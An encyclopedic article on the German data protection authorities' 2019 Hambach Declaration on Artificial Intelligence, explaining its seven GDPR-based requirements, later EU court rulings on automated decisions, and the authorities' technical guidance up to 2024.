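# The Hambach Declaration on Artificial Intelligence (2019)

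## How the declaration came about, 2018 to April 2019

The Hambach Declaration on Artificial Intelligence is a five-page resolution on how data protection law applies to AI. The Datenschutzkonferenz (DSK), the conference of Germany's independent federal and state data protection authorities, adopted it on 3 April 2019 at Hambach Castle in Neustadt an der Weinstraße, Rhineland-Palatinate. It centres on seven requirements for AI systems that process personal data. The authorities derived these mainly from the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which had applied for less than a year, and in part from constitutional rights such as human dignity.

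The Datenschutzkonferenz had the AI of 2019 in mind when it wrote the declaration, more than three years before ChatGPT came out. The German original, *Hambacher Erklärung zur Künstlichen Intelligenz* (2019), gives examples from medicine, where neural networks could already recognise complex tumours and software could detect depression from a person's voice or behaviour on social networks. It also describes a company's recruitment tool that rated women much lower than men because the company had trained it on the applications of past hires, most of them men.

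### The GDPR and the authorities that enforce it

The GDPR governs the processing of personal data, meaning any information relating to an identified or identifiable living person, whom it calls the data subject. This includes names, as well as customer numbers and voice recordings if someone can trace them to an individual. Most of the duties fall on the controller, the person or body that decides why and how to process the data. A hospital that runs its patients' scans through a diagnostic program is a controller. The firm that wrote the program is also a controller if it trained the program on personal data for its own purposes, but a firm that only sells finished software usually is not. The GDPR therefore covers the makers of AI systems only in part.

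Every EU member state must have at least one supervisory authority, an independent public body that handles complaints, inspects controllers and can order them to change or stop what they are doing with personal data. It can also fine them up to €20 million or, for a company, 4 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Germany has eighteen such authorities in the DSK. The Federal Commissioner for Data Protection and Freedom of Information (BfDI) oversees federal bodies and a few industries such as telecommunications. The state authorities oversee state and local government and most private companies. Bavaria has one authority for government bodies and another for companies.

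The DSK's purpose is to bring the eighteen authorities to as uniform a view of data protection law as possible, according to the BfDI's *28. Tätigkeitsbericht zum Datenschutz* (2020), the federal commissioner's annual report for 2019. In 2019 it held two ordinary and three interim conferences and passed nine resolutions and eleven decisions. The chair changes every year. The chair organises the meetings and represents the conference publicly, according to Der Bayerische Landesbeauftragte für den Datenschutz's *Ergebnisse der 97. Konferenz der unabhängigen Datenschutzaufsichtsbehörden des Bundes und der Länder* (2019), a press release on the Hambach meeting by the Bavarian commissioner for public bodies.

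DSK resolutions are not legally binding. The GDPR gives each supervisory authority its own powers to investigate, issue orders and impose fines, and in 2019 no German statute gave the conference any power over its members or third parties. The members also take no instructions from each other or from a government; the Bavarian commissioner's press release ends with a reminder that the state parliament elects him and nobody can direct him. A resolution therefore only states publicly how the authorities interpret the law. Ignoring it is not itself a violation, but if their interpretation is correct, a company that ignores it is in breach of the GDPR, and the authority responsible for that company can act. If the company sues, the court will apply the GDPR, not the resolution.

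That prospect was real enough to give the DSK's interpretations some weight. In 2019 the data protection authority of Rhineland-Palatinate (LfDI Rheinland-Pfalz) alone issued 27 reprimands, 13 orders and 10 fines, according to its annual report, *Tätigkeitsbericht zum Datenschutz 2019* (2020). These figures cover all data protection cases, and the report does not count AI cases separately.

### The AI strategy and the Data Ethics Commission

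On 18 July 2018, Germany's federal cabinet adopted the key points of a national AI strategy. According to the final opinion of the Data Ethics Commission (Datenethikkommission), the government set up the commission on the same day to work out ethical standards for data and algorithms.

The German Federal Government published its full *Artificial Intelligence Strategy* in November 2018. In it, three ministries set out plans to spend about €3 billion up to 2025, starting with €500 million from the 2019 budget, and to create at least 100 new professorships. They wanted "AI made in Germany" to become a globally recognised quality mark. Their three goals were competitiveness, responsible use of AI for the good of society, and the integration of AI into society "in ethical, legal, cultural and institutional terms". They also wanted companies and researchers to make more use of German data, while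 strictly observing data security and people's right to control their personal data.

In the declaration the authorities expressly welcomed one side of this policy, the design of AI in keeping with fundamental rights. They described "AI made in Germany" as a way of making sure that the basic values and freedoms of Germany and the EU continue to shape life there even when AI is in wide use. They mentioned, without comment, the aim of bringing Germany to the top of the world in AI. The government had largely postponed the harder question of how a country can open up its data for AI while following a law that limits the use of personal data. To address it, the government planned a round table with data protection authorities and business associations, who were to write joint guidelines on AI and data protection. The authorities wrote the Hambach Declaration by themselves, so it is not a product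 of that joint work.

The Data Ethics Commission was prominent in the politics of the time but played a small part in the declaration. It began work on 4 September 2018 and had until autumn 2019 to deliver its guidelines, according to the Federal Ministry of the Interior and Community's web page *Data Ethics Commission*. On 9 October 2018 it issued recommendations for the government's AI strategy. The DSK cited these once, in a footnote on the meaning of AI. It took its working definition from a government statement in a parliamentary paper, which describes AI as technical systems that work on problems independently, adapt to changed conditions and learn from new data. The footnote adds the techniques that the commission had identified as foundations of AI: pattern recognition, machine learning, and methods of heuristic search (looking for a solution by rules of thumb), inference and action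 planning. The DSK did not refer to the commission in any of the seven requirements.

Ulrich Kelber, who became federal commissioner on 7 January 2019, was also a personal link between the commission and the DSK, as he sat on the commission and his authority was a DSK member. He took office three months after the October 2018 recommendations, so the link matters more for the commission's final opinion of October 2019 than for the Hambach text.

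### The international declaration of October 2018

On 23 October 2018, the 40th International Conference of Data Protection and Privacy Commissioners (ICDPPC), meeting in Brussels, adopted a declaration on ethics and data protection in AI. The German version, *Erklärung zu Ethik und Datenschutz im Bereich der künstlichen Intelligenz* (2018), lists three authors: the French authority, the Italian authority and the European Data Protection Supervisor, who oversees the EU's own institutions. It lists the German federal commissioner, then Andrea Voßhoff, among the fourteen supporting authorities.

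The commissioners agreed on six guiding principles: fairness, accountability, transparency, attention to privacy from the design stage, stronger rights for individuals, and action against bias. The Hambach Declaration contains many of the same ideas. Both texts require that data be used only in ways compatible with the purpose for which they were first collected, and both call for intelligible systems and safeguards against discrimination. The DSK may have adapted the Brussels text for Germany, but the Hambach Declaration does not refer to it. A common source in European data protection law would explain the similarities just as well, since the three authorities that wrote the Brussels text were all European.

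The commissioners in Brussels wrote about ethics, effects on groups and on society as a whole, and investment in research, and mostly said what "should" happen. The DSK instead stated requirements and cited articles of the GDPR for nearly all of them. It also gave a separate heading to data minimisation, which is not one of the six Brussels principles. Under this rule, a controller may process only the personal data it needs for its purpose.

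The international conference invited public comments on its declaration until 15 February 2019, and these show what objections were being raised while the DSK was preparing its own text. The ICDPPC's *Report on 2019 Activities / 2019-2021 Forward Looking Plan* (2019) summarizes the 17 submissions, eight of which came from business. Digital Europe, a trade association, complained that applying data protection principles to all AI overstates the problem, because some AI involves no personal data. The think tank CIPL argued that it is practically impossible to explain why certain complex algorithms arrive at a particular result. The Bavarian commissioner, the only German authority to take part, warned against one party or market player gaining too much power.

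Seven weeks after the consultation closed, the DSK adopted a text that avoids the first of these objections because it sets requirements for systems that process personal data. The text does not accommodate the second objection. One of its seven requirements is that AI be explainable, and this also covers the process by which a decision is reached. There is no record of whether the drafters knew of the submissions.

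### Kugelmann's year in the chair

Dieter Kugelmann, the state commissioner of Rhineland-Palatinate, took over the chair of the DSK at the turn of 2018/19. He made AI the theme of his year, though an article from his office, Kugelmann (2019), in *Rahmenbedingungen für eine digitale Gesundheitsversorgung aktiv gestalten*, names the protection of health data as another priority. As LfDI Rheinland-Pfalz reported, he then created an AI task force from the staff of the German data protection authorities, and this group drafted the declaration. It later drafted the technical recommendations that the DSK adopted in November 2019. If Kugelmann set up the task force when he became chair, it had about three months to draft the declaration.

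The drafters were officials who applied the GDPR to complaints and inspections in their daily work, which helps to explain why they asked what existing law already required of AI. Lawyers had already begun to answer that question. *Künstliche Intelligenz* (Mester, 2018), a short article in a German data protection journal, listed a written impact assessment and adequate security measures among the duties that come with using AI. Both also appear in the declaration.

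Ermert (2019) reported in *EU-Datenschutzkonferenz*, for the news site Heise Online, that most participants at a large data protection conference in Brussels in January 2019 agreed that the GDPR was not enough to rein in AI. Paul Nemitz of the European Commission's justice department argued there for further regulation, even if it hindered AI development, because companies that tried to behave ethically would otherwise be at a disadvantage. The DSK's approach is compatible with this view. The authorities wrote in the declaration's opening paragraph that the legislature must set the essential conditions for the use of AI and that the supervisory authorities must enforce them. They added that controllers could not wait for new legislation, because the GDPR already applied to them.

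### The meeting at Hambach Castle

The DSK held its 97th conference on 3 and 4 April 2019. Besides AI, the agenda included the consequences of a no-deal Brexit, the joint responsibility of Facebook and the operators of Facebook pages, and the analysis of faces in video recordings for advertising. The authorities also adopted guidance for online services on passwords and logins, after a hacking attack on politicians and other public figures had come to light in January.

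The chair organises the meetings, so Rhineland-Palatinate was a natural location, but the choice of Hambach was a political gesture. In May 1832 some 20,000 to 30,000 people gathered at the castle ruins for the Hambach Festival, which its organisers announced as a popular celebration because the authorities restricted political assemblies. Speakers demanded freedom of the press, civil rights and a united Germany, and the crowd carried black, red and gold, which later became the colours of the national flag. The states of the German Confederation responded with tighter controls on the press and on assembly. Germans now regard the castle as one of the birthplaces of their democracy.

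In their joint press release, the Datenschutzkonferenz's *Datenschützer beschließen Hambacher Erklärung zur Künstlichen Intelligenz* (2019), the authorities explained that they had chosen this historic site of the struggle for freedom to show their will to defend fundamental rights and to help secure freedom in the digital world. BfDI later wrote of a deliberate echo of the 1832 demands for freedom and democracy. National unity, the festival's other major demand, appears in neither account. Hendrik Hering, the president of the state parliament, welcomed the participants and called parliaments and data protection commissioners allies in protecting citizens' self-determination.

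The setting also influenced the wording. The English version of the Datenschutzkonferenz's *Hambach Declaration on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) opens by calling AI systems "a substantial challenge for freedom and democracy in our legal order". The same paragraph ends with the hope for a future in which people, not machines, decide about people, and the authorities presented this as the main point in their press release. This language gave the press something to quote, and it is lofty for a document that consists largely of references to articles of the GDPR.

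Neither the press release nor the annual reports of Kugelmann and Kelber contain a vote count, so it is unclear whether all eighteen authorities supported the text. The public presentation was nevertheless joint. Thuringia's commissioner sent the declaration to the press on 5 April, and the Bavarian release of 8 April repeats the DSK's passage on AI almost word for word. LfDI Rheinland-Pfalz later reported lively interest among the press and the public and said that private business had taken notice, but it had initiated the declaration, so this is not an independent assessment.

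In their press release, the authorities described the seven requirements as duties that controllers already had under data protection law. Kelber included the full declaration in the annual report he submitted to the president of the Bundestag in 2020, and recommended that those who put AI into practice observe the requirements. He also recommended writing the "principle of explainability" into statute, which suggests that he did not consider existing law sufficient, at least on this point.

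## The seven requirements and their legal basis

The seven requirements make up the second and longest part of the declaration. The Datenschutzkonferenz introduced them by citing Articles 5 and 25 of the GDPR. Article 5 lists the principles for all processing of personal data, such as fairness, purpose limitation and data minimisation. Article 25 requires controllers to build these principles into their systems from the planning stage. The GDPR has no separate chapter on AI, so most of the requirements apply its general principles to AI.

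### The hiring example

Nearly every requirement applies to the recruitment tool described in the authorities' introduction, which rated women lower after being trained on applications from hires who were mostly men. The company wanted to select applicants without human prejudice. It did not make sex a criterion, and the system did not have that information.

The authorities did not name the company, but it was probably Amazon. *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women* (Dastin, 2018), a Reuters report published six months before the Hambach meeting, describes programs Amazon had been building since 2014 to rate job candidates from one to five stars. By 2015 the company had realised that the programs did not treat men and women equally. They marked down résumés containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and graduates of two women's colleges.

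The match is not exact. According to Dastin, Amazon trained its models on résumés submitted over ten years, not only the successful ones. The authorities also described a system in use, whereas Amazon said its recruiters never used the tool to evaluate candidates, though it did not dispute that they had looked at the recommendations.

A system can discriminate in this way because other details stand in for sex. In *Why Amazon's Automated Hiring Tool Discriminated Against Women*, an article for the American Civil Liberties Union, Goodman pointed out that a tool looking for résumés like those in its training data will almost inevitably reproduce the makeup of the existing workforce.

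### 1. AI must not turn people into objects

The first requirement rests on human dignity, which Article 1 of the German constitution and Article 1 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights guarantee. German constitutional lawyers often explain dignity by saying that the state may not treat a person as a mere object. The authorities applied this idea to AI, above all to AI used by the state.

The corresponding GDPR rule, Article 22, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. Paal writes in *Artificial Intelligence as a Challenge for Data Protection Law* that the rule is meant to keep people from becoming mere objects of computer programs, and the DSK understood it the same way.

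A controller may still fully automate such a decision if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if a statute permits it, or if the person has explicitly consented. The person must then be able to obtain human intervention, express their view and contest the decision. The Hambach Declaration lists these rights without limiting them to fully automated decisions, so it goes further than Article 22. Outside that article, it relies on the principles of lawfulness, accountability and fairness in Article 5, which do not mention a right to human intervention.

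Much therefore depends on what counts as an automated decision, since most companies have an employee who formally makes the final decision. The EU Court of Justice first interpreted Article 22 in December 2023, as Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023) noted, in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), better known as SCHUFA after the German credit agency. A lender had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA supplied negative information about her. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the individual factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added that its customers made the decisions. The data protection commissioner of Hesse, a member of the DSK, rejected her complaint in June 2020, fourteen months after the Hambach meeting.

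The Court held that calculating a score is itself a decision under Article 22 if a third party "draws strongly" on it. The German court had found that banks almost always refused the loan when the score was too low. The Court reasoned that if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, nobody would have to explain the score, because the agency would not have made the decision and the bank would not know how the agency had calculated the score. The Court also read Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, which applies even if the person concerned never invokes it.

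Recital 71, in the GDPR's preamble, gives online recruiting without human intervention as an example of what Article 22 covers. According to Dastin's sources, Amazon's recruiters never relied on the rankings alone, so the article might not have applied. SCHUFA weakens this defence where an outside firm scores the applicants and the employer rejects almost everyone with a low score. The Court did not decide whether the defence is also weaker when an employer runs the tool itself and has a member of staff confirm the results.

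### 2. AI may serve only legitimate purposes

Under Article 5(1)(b) GDPR, a controller may collect personal data only for "specified, explicit and legitimate purposes". The declaration's second requirement adds that the purposes of AI must be legitimate under the constitution, without citing a constitutional article. The constitution already binds government agencies, but it is unclear what the addition means for private companies, which German fundamental rights bind only indirectly.

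The requirement also covers the reuse of data. A controller that wants to use data for a new purpose must check under Article 6(4) whether that purpose is compatible with the original one. The criteria include the link between the two purposes, the context in which the controller collected the data, how sensitive the data are, the possible consequences for people, and safeguards such as pseudonymisation. The authorities said expressly that this also applies to training AI systems. Companies often train these systems on data they already hold for other reasons.

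In the hiring example, applicants sent in résumés to be considered for a job, and the company later used them to build software. The purposes are related, but an applicant rejected years ago would hardly expect this use. The company would have a better case if it had removed the names and told applicants in advance.

Paal argues that purpose limitation conflicts with the basic idea of self-learning systems, because developers often cannot know beforehand what a system will learn or what it will be useful for. Paal thinks a strict reading of Article 6(4) would make it impossible to use AI with enough legal certainty, and advises naming AI as a purpose when collecting the data. This is workable for new applications but does not help with data already collected, such as a ten-year archive.

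### 3. AI must be transparent, traceable and explainable

The third requirement is the most disputed. Article 5(1)(a) requires a controller to process personal data in a way the data subject can follow, and Article 12 requires it to provide information in a clear and accessible form. The authorities took this to include information about the process and, where relevant, the training data. The Declaration also requires decisions based on the use of AI to be explainable. The controller must explain the result and, for as long as it uses the system, make it possible to trace how the decision came about.

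The GDPR's wording is narrower. Articles 13, 14 and 15 guarantee people "meaningful information about the logic involved" only for automated decisions under Article 22. A right to an explanation of the individual decision appears only in recital 71, and recitals are not binding.

Scholars had been arguing about these provisions since before the GDPR applied. In *Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist* (2017), Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi distinguished between explaining how a system works in general and explaining a specific decision. For example, a lender could tell all its customers which types of data its credit scoring uses, or tell one customer which of her data affected her score and how heavily. They concluded that the GDPR grants only a right to the general information, a "right to be informed". An earlier draft had included a right to an explanation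 of specific decisions, which legislators appeared to have dropped on purpose.

In *Meaningful Information and the Right to Explanation*, Selbst and Powles (2017) replied that Articles 13 to 15 amount to a right to explanation, whatever it is called. They argued that information is meaningful if it at least enables people to exercise their rights. In *Enslaving the Algorithm*, Edwards and Veale (2018) were sceptical about Article 22, which they saw mainly as a right to stop the processing unless a human reviews the decision.

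The Court of Justice of the European Union settled much of this in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet found her not creditworthy enough. When she asked for the reasons, the agency sent her a score that showed very good credit standing. It said it had given equal weight to certain socio-demographic data about her.

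The Court held that Article 15 gives people in her position "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the mechanism worked and of its result. Even if the mechanism is complex, the controller must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied in a way that lets the person understand which of their data it used. Neither a complex formula nor a description of every step is enough, because neither is concise and intelligible.

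The Court added that, for a credit profile, it might be enough to say how far different data would have changed the result. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) had proposed such explanations in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, although they too believed the GDPR contained no binding right to them. The Court also limited the trade secrets defence. A company that wants to keep information secret must show it to the supervisory authority or a court, which then weighs the interests in the individual case.

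The judgment supports the DSK on Article 22 decisions. Like the DSK, the Court requires an account of the process as well as the result, and its reading is hard to reconcile with a mere right to be informed. The judgment also supersedes Paal's view, first presented in 2020, that people should receive only general information about how the technology works.

However, when a human really makes the decision with AI's help, the authorities' claim rests only on the general principle of transparency, and neither judgment confirms it. *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* (2026), a paper on credit scoring, reports that scholars still disagree about whether the GDPR contains a full right to explanation.

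A further objection is that a correct explanation can still be of little use. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) attributes to Edwards and Veale the point that people need an explanation they can use to contest or correct something. Suppose a rejected applicant learns that she would have received four stars instead of two if her application had not included the words "women's chess club captain". She then has evidence of discrimination. But the employer chooses which explanation to give, and could just as truthfully tell her that two more years of experience would have had the same effect. *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (2022) argues more generally that explanations produced after the fact are unsuitable where the two sides have opposing interests.

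More technical detail would help an applicant's lawyer or expert check the employer's account, but the Court does not require controllers to give the applicant that detail. *Dun & Bradstreet: A Pyrrhic Victory for the Contestation of AI under the GDPR* criticises the judgment for this, and for the burdensome procedure on trade secrets.

Poscher (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Right to Data Protection*, doubts that self-learning systems can meet the GDPR's requirements. After enough rounds of training, even the programmers no longer know which data the system processed, or how it processed and weighted them. Poscher would therefore assess the risks that a system as a whole poses to rights such as liberty and equality, instead of requiring a justification for every act of processing. The objection is strongest against the DSK's wish for full traceability. It is weaker against the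 Court's narrower requirement, because a company can often say which of an applicant's details it entered into a system, and test how changing them affects the result, without reconstructing the training.

### 4. AI must avoid discrimination

The fourth requirement is the only one for which the authorities cited no article. They argued that discriminatory processing violates the GDPR's principles that processing must be fair, appropriate and restricted to legitimate purposes, all of which are in Article 5. They did not mention Germany's equal treatment legislation, which prohibits sex discrimination in hiring but which data protection authorities do not enforce.

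The controller must assess the risks to people's rights before it uses a system, with the aim of reliably ruling out even hidden discrimination, and must keep monitoring those risks while the system is running. The hiring example shows why leaving sex out of the data is not enough. Amazon changed its programs to treat the suspicious terms neutrally, but Dastin's sources said the programs might still find other discriminatory ways of sorting candidates.

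To detect such effects, an employer has to compare the results for women and men, so it needs to know each applicant's sex. Testing for discrimination by ethnic origin or health is harder, because Article 9 GDPR generally prohibits processing such data. The authorities did not say how a controller should resolve this conflict or how to measure discrimination. An employer could compare the shares of women and men that the tool recommends, or the shares of well-qualified women and men that it wrongly rejects. A tool may do well on one measure and badly on the other.

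The duty has had a firmer legal basis since SCHUFA, at least for some automated decisions. The Court held that a national law permitting such decisions must require controllers to use appropriate statistical methods and prevent discriminatory effects, safeguards it took from recital 71. For systems that only assist a human, the duty still depends on the general principles. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) likewise notes that many kinds of automated decisions fall outside the GDPR's specific rules.

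### 5. Data minimisation applies to AI

Article 5(1)(c) GDPR requires personal data to be "adequate, relevant and limited to what is necessary" for the purpose of the processing. The authorities acknowledged that AI systems typically use large amounts of training data, but insisted that the rule still applies. The controller must check what data it needs, and may find that completely anonymous data are enough.

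Paal considers data minimisation one of the most problematic principles for AI. Developers need large amounts of data and can hardly predict which data will prove useful, and a system with access to only some sources may produce distorted results. Industry associations, which are interested parties, complain about data protection law as a whole more than this one principle. Bitkom, which represents Germany's digital industry, reports that companies of all sizes have problems developing AI in line with data protection rules. The European AI Forum's *Digital Omnibus on Data* (2026) argues that the United States and China have made large-scale training easier, while European start-ups face legal uncertainty and enforcement that varies from country to country.

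The conflict is smaller than it looks, because the GDPR sets no upper limit on the amount of data. A controller may use a million records if its purpose requires a million. Data must also be "adequate", which counts against using too few. An employer whose archive contains hardly any women, for example, may need more of their résumés to avoid discrimination. But it does not need home addresses, photographs or dates of birth. It would also have to justify keeping ten years of identifiable applications, because Article 5(1)(e) lets it store them only for as long as its purpose requires.

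This answer works only if the purpose is clear. In its 2024 guidance, the DSK therefore asks controllers to define the purpose before they use an AI application, because otherwise nobody can check whether the data are necessary (quoted in training slides by Digitalakademie BW, 2024). Paal starts from the same connection but concludes that the necessity test becomes largely meaningless if the purpose is still open. The DSK has the better argument for a hiring tool, but Paal's objection is difficult to answer for a model that its developer wants to use for almost anything. The authorities did not address such models in 2019.

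The simplest way to avoid the GDPR's restrictions is to use anonymous data, which the regulation does not cover. But removing the names from a résumé rarely makes it anonymous, because an unusual career can identify someone. Paal considers the risk of re-identification a serious problem and says location data are virtually impossible to anonymise. Poscher would accept a small remaining risk as part of everyday digital life if the safeguards are good enough.

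### 6. AI needs responsibility

An AI system usually involves several parties, such as the developer, the supplier and the company that uses it. The authorities required them to establish who is responsible for what and to communicate this clearly. The controller must comply with the principles in Article 5 and with people's rights under Articles 12 and following, such as access and erasure. When responsibility is unclear, people can be left without an explanation, as in SCHUFA, where the agency referred to its customers' decisions and the customers could not explain the agency's score.

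Article 32 also requires the controller to keep the processing secure, and the authorities included protection against outsiders who manipulate the results. Amazon's models favoured verbs such as "executed" and "captured", which were more common on male engineers' résumés. An applicant who knew this could have added those verbs to manipulate the result.

Finally, the authorities expected that using AI with personal data would usually require an impact assessment under Article 35, a written analysis of the risks to people. The GDPR requires one when processing is likely to pose a high risk, and always requires one for extensive automated evaluation of people that leads to significant decisions about them. A hiring tool would often meet that description. The DSK's expectation covers many more systems, including ones that make no decisions about anyone, though it allows exceptions.

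### 7. AI needs technical and organisational standards

The last requirement concerns the safeguards that controllers must adopt under Articles 24 and 25. The authorities named only one, pseudonymisation, which means replacing names and other identifiers with codes and keeping the key separately. They warned that a person does not become pseudonymous merely by seeming to disappear in a large mass of data. In the hiring example, pseudonymisation would have protected the applicants' identities but not helped the women among them, because the telling words would have remained in the résumés.

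The authorities admitted that there were no specific standards or detailed requirements for AI yet. They tasked business and science with developing good practice and promised to take an active part. Controllers therefore risked fines for failing to take measures that nobody had specified. Seven months later, the DSK began to fill the gap itself with its *Empfehlungen für eine datenschutzkonforme Gestaltung von KI-Systemen* (2019), a resolution that introduced its position paper of the same year.

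### Questions the authorities left open

The declaration does not specify when a controller may train AI on personal data. Under Article 6(1) GDPR, all processing needs a legal basis, such as consent, a contract or a legitimate interest that outweighs the interests of the people concerned. The second requirement covers only whether training is compatible with the purpose the data was originally collected for. Paal stresses that compatibility does not replace a legal basis, and considers consent and legitimate interests the two realistic options for AI.

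The employer in the example would have difficulty relying on either consent or legitimate interests. Applicants may not feel free to refuse consent, and they can withdraw it at any time, after which the employer would have to delete their data. Paal doubts that this is practicable once a system has learned from the data. An employer relying on legitimate interests would have to weigh its wish for faster hiring against the interests of people it had rejected, and the GDPR offers little guidance on how to do so. Without a valid basis, the training is unlawful even if the employer meets all the other requirements. The data protection authority of Baden-Württemberg, a DSK member, later published a discussion paper on the subject, *Rechtsgrundlagen im Datenschutz beim Einsatz von Künstlicher Intelligenz* (2023).

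The authorities also did not say whether a trained model itself contains personal data. If it does, anyone who stores the model or passes it on is processing personal data and needs a legal basis, and the people in the training data may be able to demand access or erasure. If it does not, a company could delete the résumés after training and keep the model, and the GDPR would apply again only when the company used it on new applicants. Amazon's models each recognised some 50,000 terms from past résumés. A low weight for the word "women's" reveals nothing about any particular woman, but the weight for a term that occurred in only one résumé might reveal something about the person who wrote it. The question matters more for large language models, which can sometimes reproduce passages of their training data word for word.

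## From requirements to technical guidance, 2019 to 2026

The Hambach Declaration left open which technical measures an AI system needs. On 6 November 2019 in Trier, the DSK adopted a resolution with a position paper that addressed this question. According to the resolution, the paper was based on the declaration and turned its legal framework into concrete technical and organisational measures. The authorities hoped these recommended measures would give controllers more certainty and show that AI and data protection are not necessarily opposed.

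The Datenschutzkonferenz's *Positionspapier der DSK zu empfohlenen technischen und organisatorischen Maßnahmen bei der Entwicklung* (2019) covers only machine learning, in which a program derives its rules from data. It lists methods ranging from linear regression to neural networks, but not language models.

### Stages and protection goals

The authorities divided the life of an AI system into six stages: design, preparation of the raw data, training, validation, use, and feedback, in which the system learns from its own results. They then asked what each stage needs in order to meet seven protection goals. These differ from the declaration's seven requirements. They come from the Standard Data Protection Model, a method German authorities use to translate the GDPR into practical safeguards. The Datenschutzkonferenz's *Orientierungshilfe zu empfohlenen technischen und organisatorischen Maßnahmen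 bei der Entwicklung* (2025), its later guidance on the same subject, defines them roughly as follows:

- Transparency: the controller can account for the processing, and people learn what happens to their data.
- Data minimisation: the same rule as in the GDPR.
- Unlinkability: the counterpart of the GDPR's purpose limitation.
- Intervenability: the controller can step in at any time, for example to correct or delete data.
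- Availability: the data are accessible and the system works when someone needs it.
- Integrity: the data remain intact, complete and up to date.
- Confidentiality: unauthorised people cannot get at the data.

In 2019 the DSK extended integrity to cover the trained model's behaviour, because a model can produce unforeseen results even if nobody has tampered with it.

An annex to the position paper lists about 70 measures, each with its stage and its goal. More than a third fall under transparency, and most of these are documentation tasks. Only one falls under availability, which ordinary IT security already largely covers. The format suits developers, who can look up what they have to do at each step. It is less helpful when two goals conflict. For instance, the DSK wanted controllers to reduce raw data to a few well-understood dimensions but also warned that one-sided minimisation can damage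 the model, and it left controllers to decide the balance.

### The main rules of 2019

The controller must record who generated the raw data, who turned them into training data, why and on what legal basis they were first collected, and which organisations have received them. It must also describe the AI system's purpose as narrowly as possible, preferably in machine-readable form, so that it can detect violations while the system is running.

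The Datenschutzkonferenz said controllers should prefer a deterministic system, meaning one whose behaviour is fully predictable, if it performs about as well as a non-deterministic one. A controller that wants to use a non-deterministic system must show in figures how much better it performs, and state the possible risks and their likelihood. This use of "deterministic" is loose. Many engineers would also apply the word to a neural network that has stopped learning, because it normally gives the same output for the same input, even though nobody can foresee that output. The rule applies most clearly to systems that keep learning in use.

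A different rule applies to neural networks in general. If two models are otherwise equivalent, the controller should choose the one people can understand. It has to justify using a neural network instead of, say, a decision tree, which reaches its result through a series of simple questions anyone can retrace.

The authorities softened their position on explainability. In April they had required decisions based on AI to be explainable. In November they acknowledged that some models cannot be explained and that methods for explaining them were still being researched. They advised controllers to try approximating a complex model with a simpler one. If the controller still cannot tell which parts of the model contribute to a decision, it should run black-box tests, feeding the model invented data and measuring how each input affects the output. These tests work with any kind of model, but they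 yield statistics about the model's behaviour, while a rejected borrower wants to know why her own application was refused.

The DSK insisted that people must be able to find out at any time how a decision about them was made. It thought they usually need little detail, mainly that an AI system was involved and where to learn more. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, the Court of Justice has since required considerably more for fully automated decisions. The DSK also suggested telling people whether they only just missed a threshold, which comes closer to what the Court requires.

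If decisions restrict people's rights particularly severely, the controller must provide an easy way for a human to intervene and must tell the people affected about it. If a decision's consequences pose a high risk to someone, the system must wait until a human approves or rejects the result. In the annex, the DSK said that AI may only prepare high-risk decisions. It cited Article 22(1) GDPR but left out the exceptions in Article 22(2). The rule is sensible advice, but it is stricter than the GDPR.

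### One rule through the stages: stand-in variables

The DSK's rules against discrimination are scattered across the paper because preventing discrimination is not one of the seven goals. One rule concerns stand-in variables, which are data that reveal something the controller is not allowed to use. The DSK gives first name, weight, purchases and combinations of these as examples of data that can reveal sex. A bank that wants to keep sex out of its lending decisions would have to guard against such variables at every stage.

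At the design stage, the bank would specify which distinctions the law forbids and write down a hypothesis about how each type of data should influence the credit decision. When preparing the data, it would document that it has deleted data on customers' sex and how it prevents the use of closely correlated substitutes. It would also correct or delete raw data that clearly lead to discrimination.

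During training and validation, the bank would check its hypothesis with black-box tests, such as comparing the scores of invented pairs of applicants who differ only in their first names. Once the system is in use, the bank would examine the variables for correlations with sex and keep checking the results. If the system learns from feedback and its output changes significantly, the bank would have to look for new risks.

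The tests with invented applicants partly solve a problem that the declaration left open. A controller may need sensitive data to detect discrimination, but invented people have no data protection rights. However, the tests reveal only the stand-in variables that the bank thinks of testing. To discover that customers of a certain shop are nearly all women, the bank needs to know the sex of real customers. The DSK did not explain how far the bank may collect such data for this purpose, or how strong a correlation has to be before the bank must drop a variable. It also tied the regular check of results to the categories in Article 9 GDPR, such as health and ethnic origin. Sex is not one of these categories, although it was the DSK's main example.

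### Language models and the guidance of May 2024

The 2019 rules work best for an organisation that develops its own system or orders one to its specifications. A company that subscribes to a chatbot usually has no influence on the training data or the choice of model. The Datenschutzkonferenz's *Künstliche Intelligenz und Datenschutz* (6 May 2024) is mainly for such organisations and focuses on large language models.

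The authorities acknowledged that users normally cannot influence the training. They still expected users to ensure that training mistakes do not affect their own processing, and to consider whether the provider had a legal basis for using personal data. A small business can hardly verify this. It can ask the provider for documentation, as the DSK recommended, but it has to trust the answer.

Much of the guidance dealt with everyday office problems that did not arise in 2019. It advised employers to provide work accounts, because a provider could build profiles of staff who used private ones. The DSK preferred closed systems, in which the user controls the inputs and outputs and the provider does not train on them. It also warned that deleting names from a prompt is often not enough. For example, a request to draft a reference for a customer adviser at a particular car dealership may identify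 the person if it is clear which company sent it and when.

The Datenschutzkonferenz kept the rule on human decisions but put it in more practical terms. The person who decides must have real discretion, and staff shortages or time pressure must not lead them to adopt the AI's proposals unchecked. Its example of a violation was an application that evaluates all the candidates for a job and sends out the interview invitations itself. This time it also mentioned exceptions, such as consent.

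The DSK also returned to discrimination in hiring. In its example, an AI application recommends preferring men, based on a company's past successful job applications. This closely resembles the recruitment tool in the declaration, but the DSK did not refer to the declaration. It also cited Germany's General Equal Treatment Act, which the declaration did not. An employer that followed the recommendation would violate this act and would therefore also process the applicants' data unlawfully.

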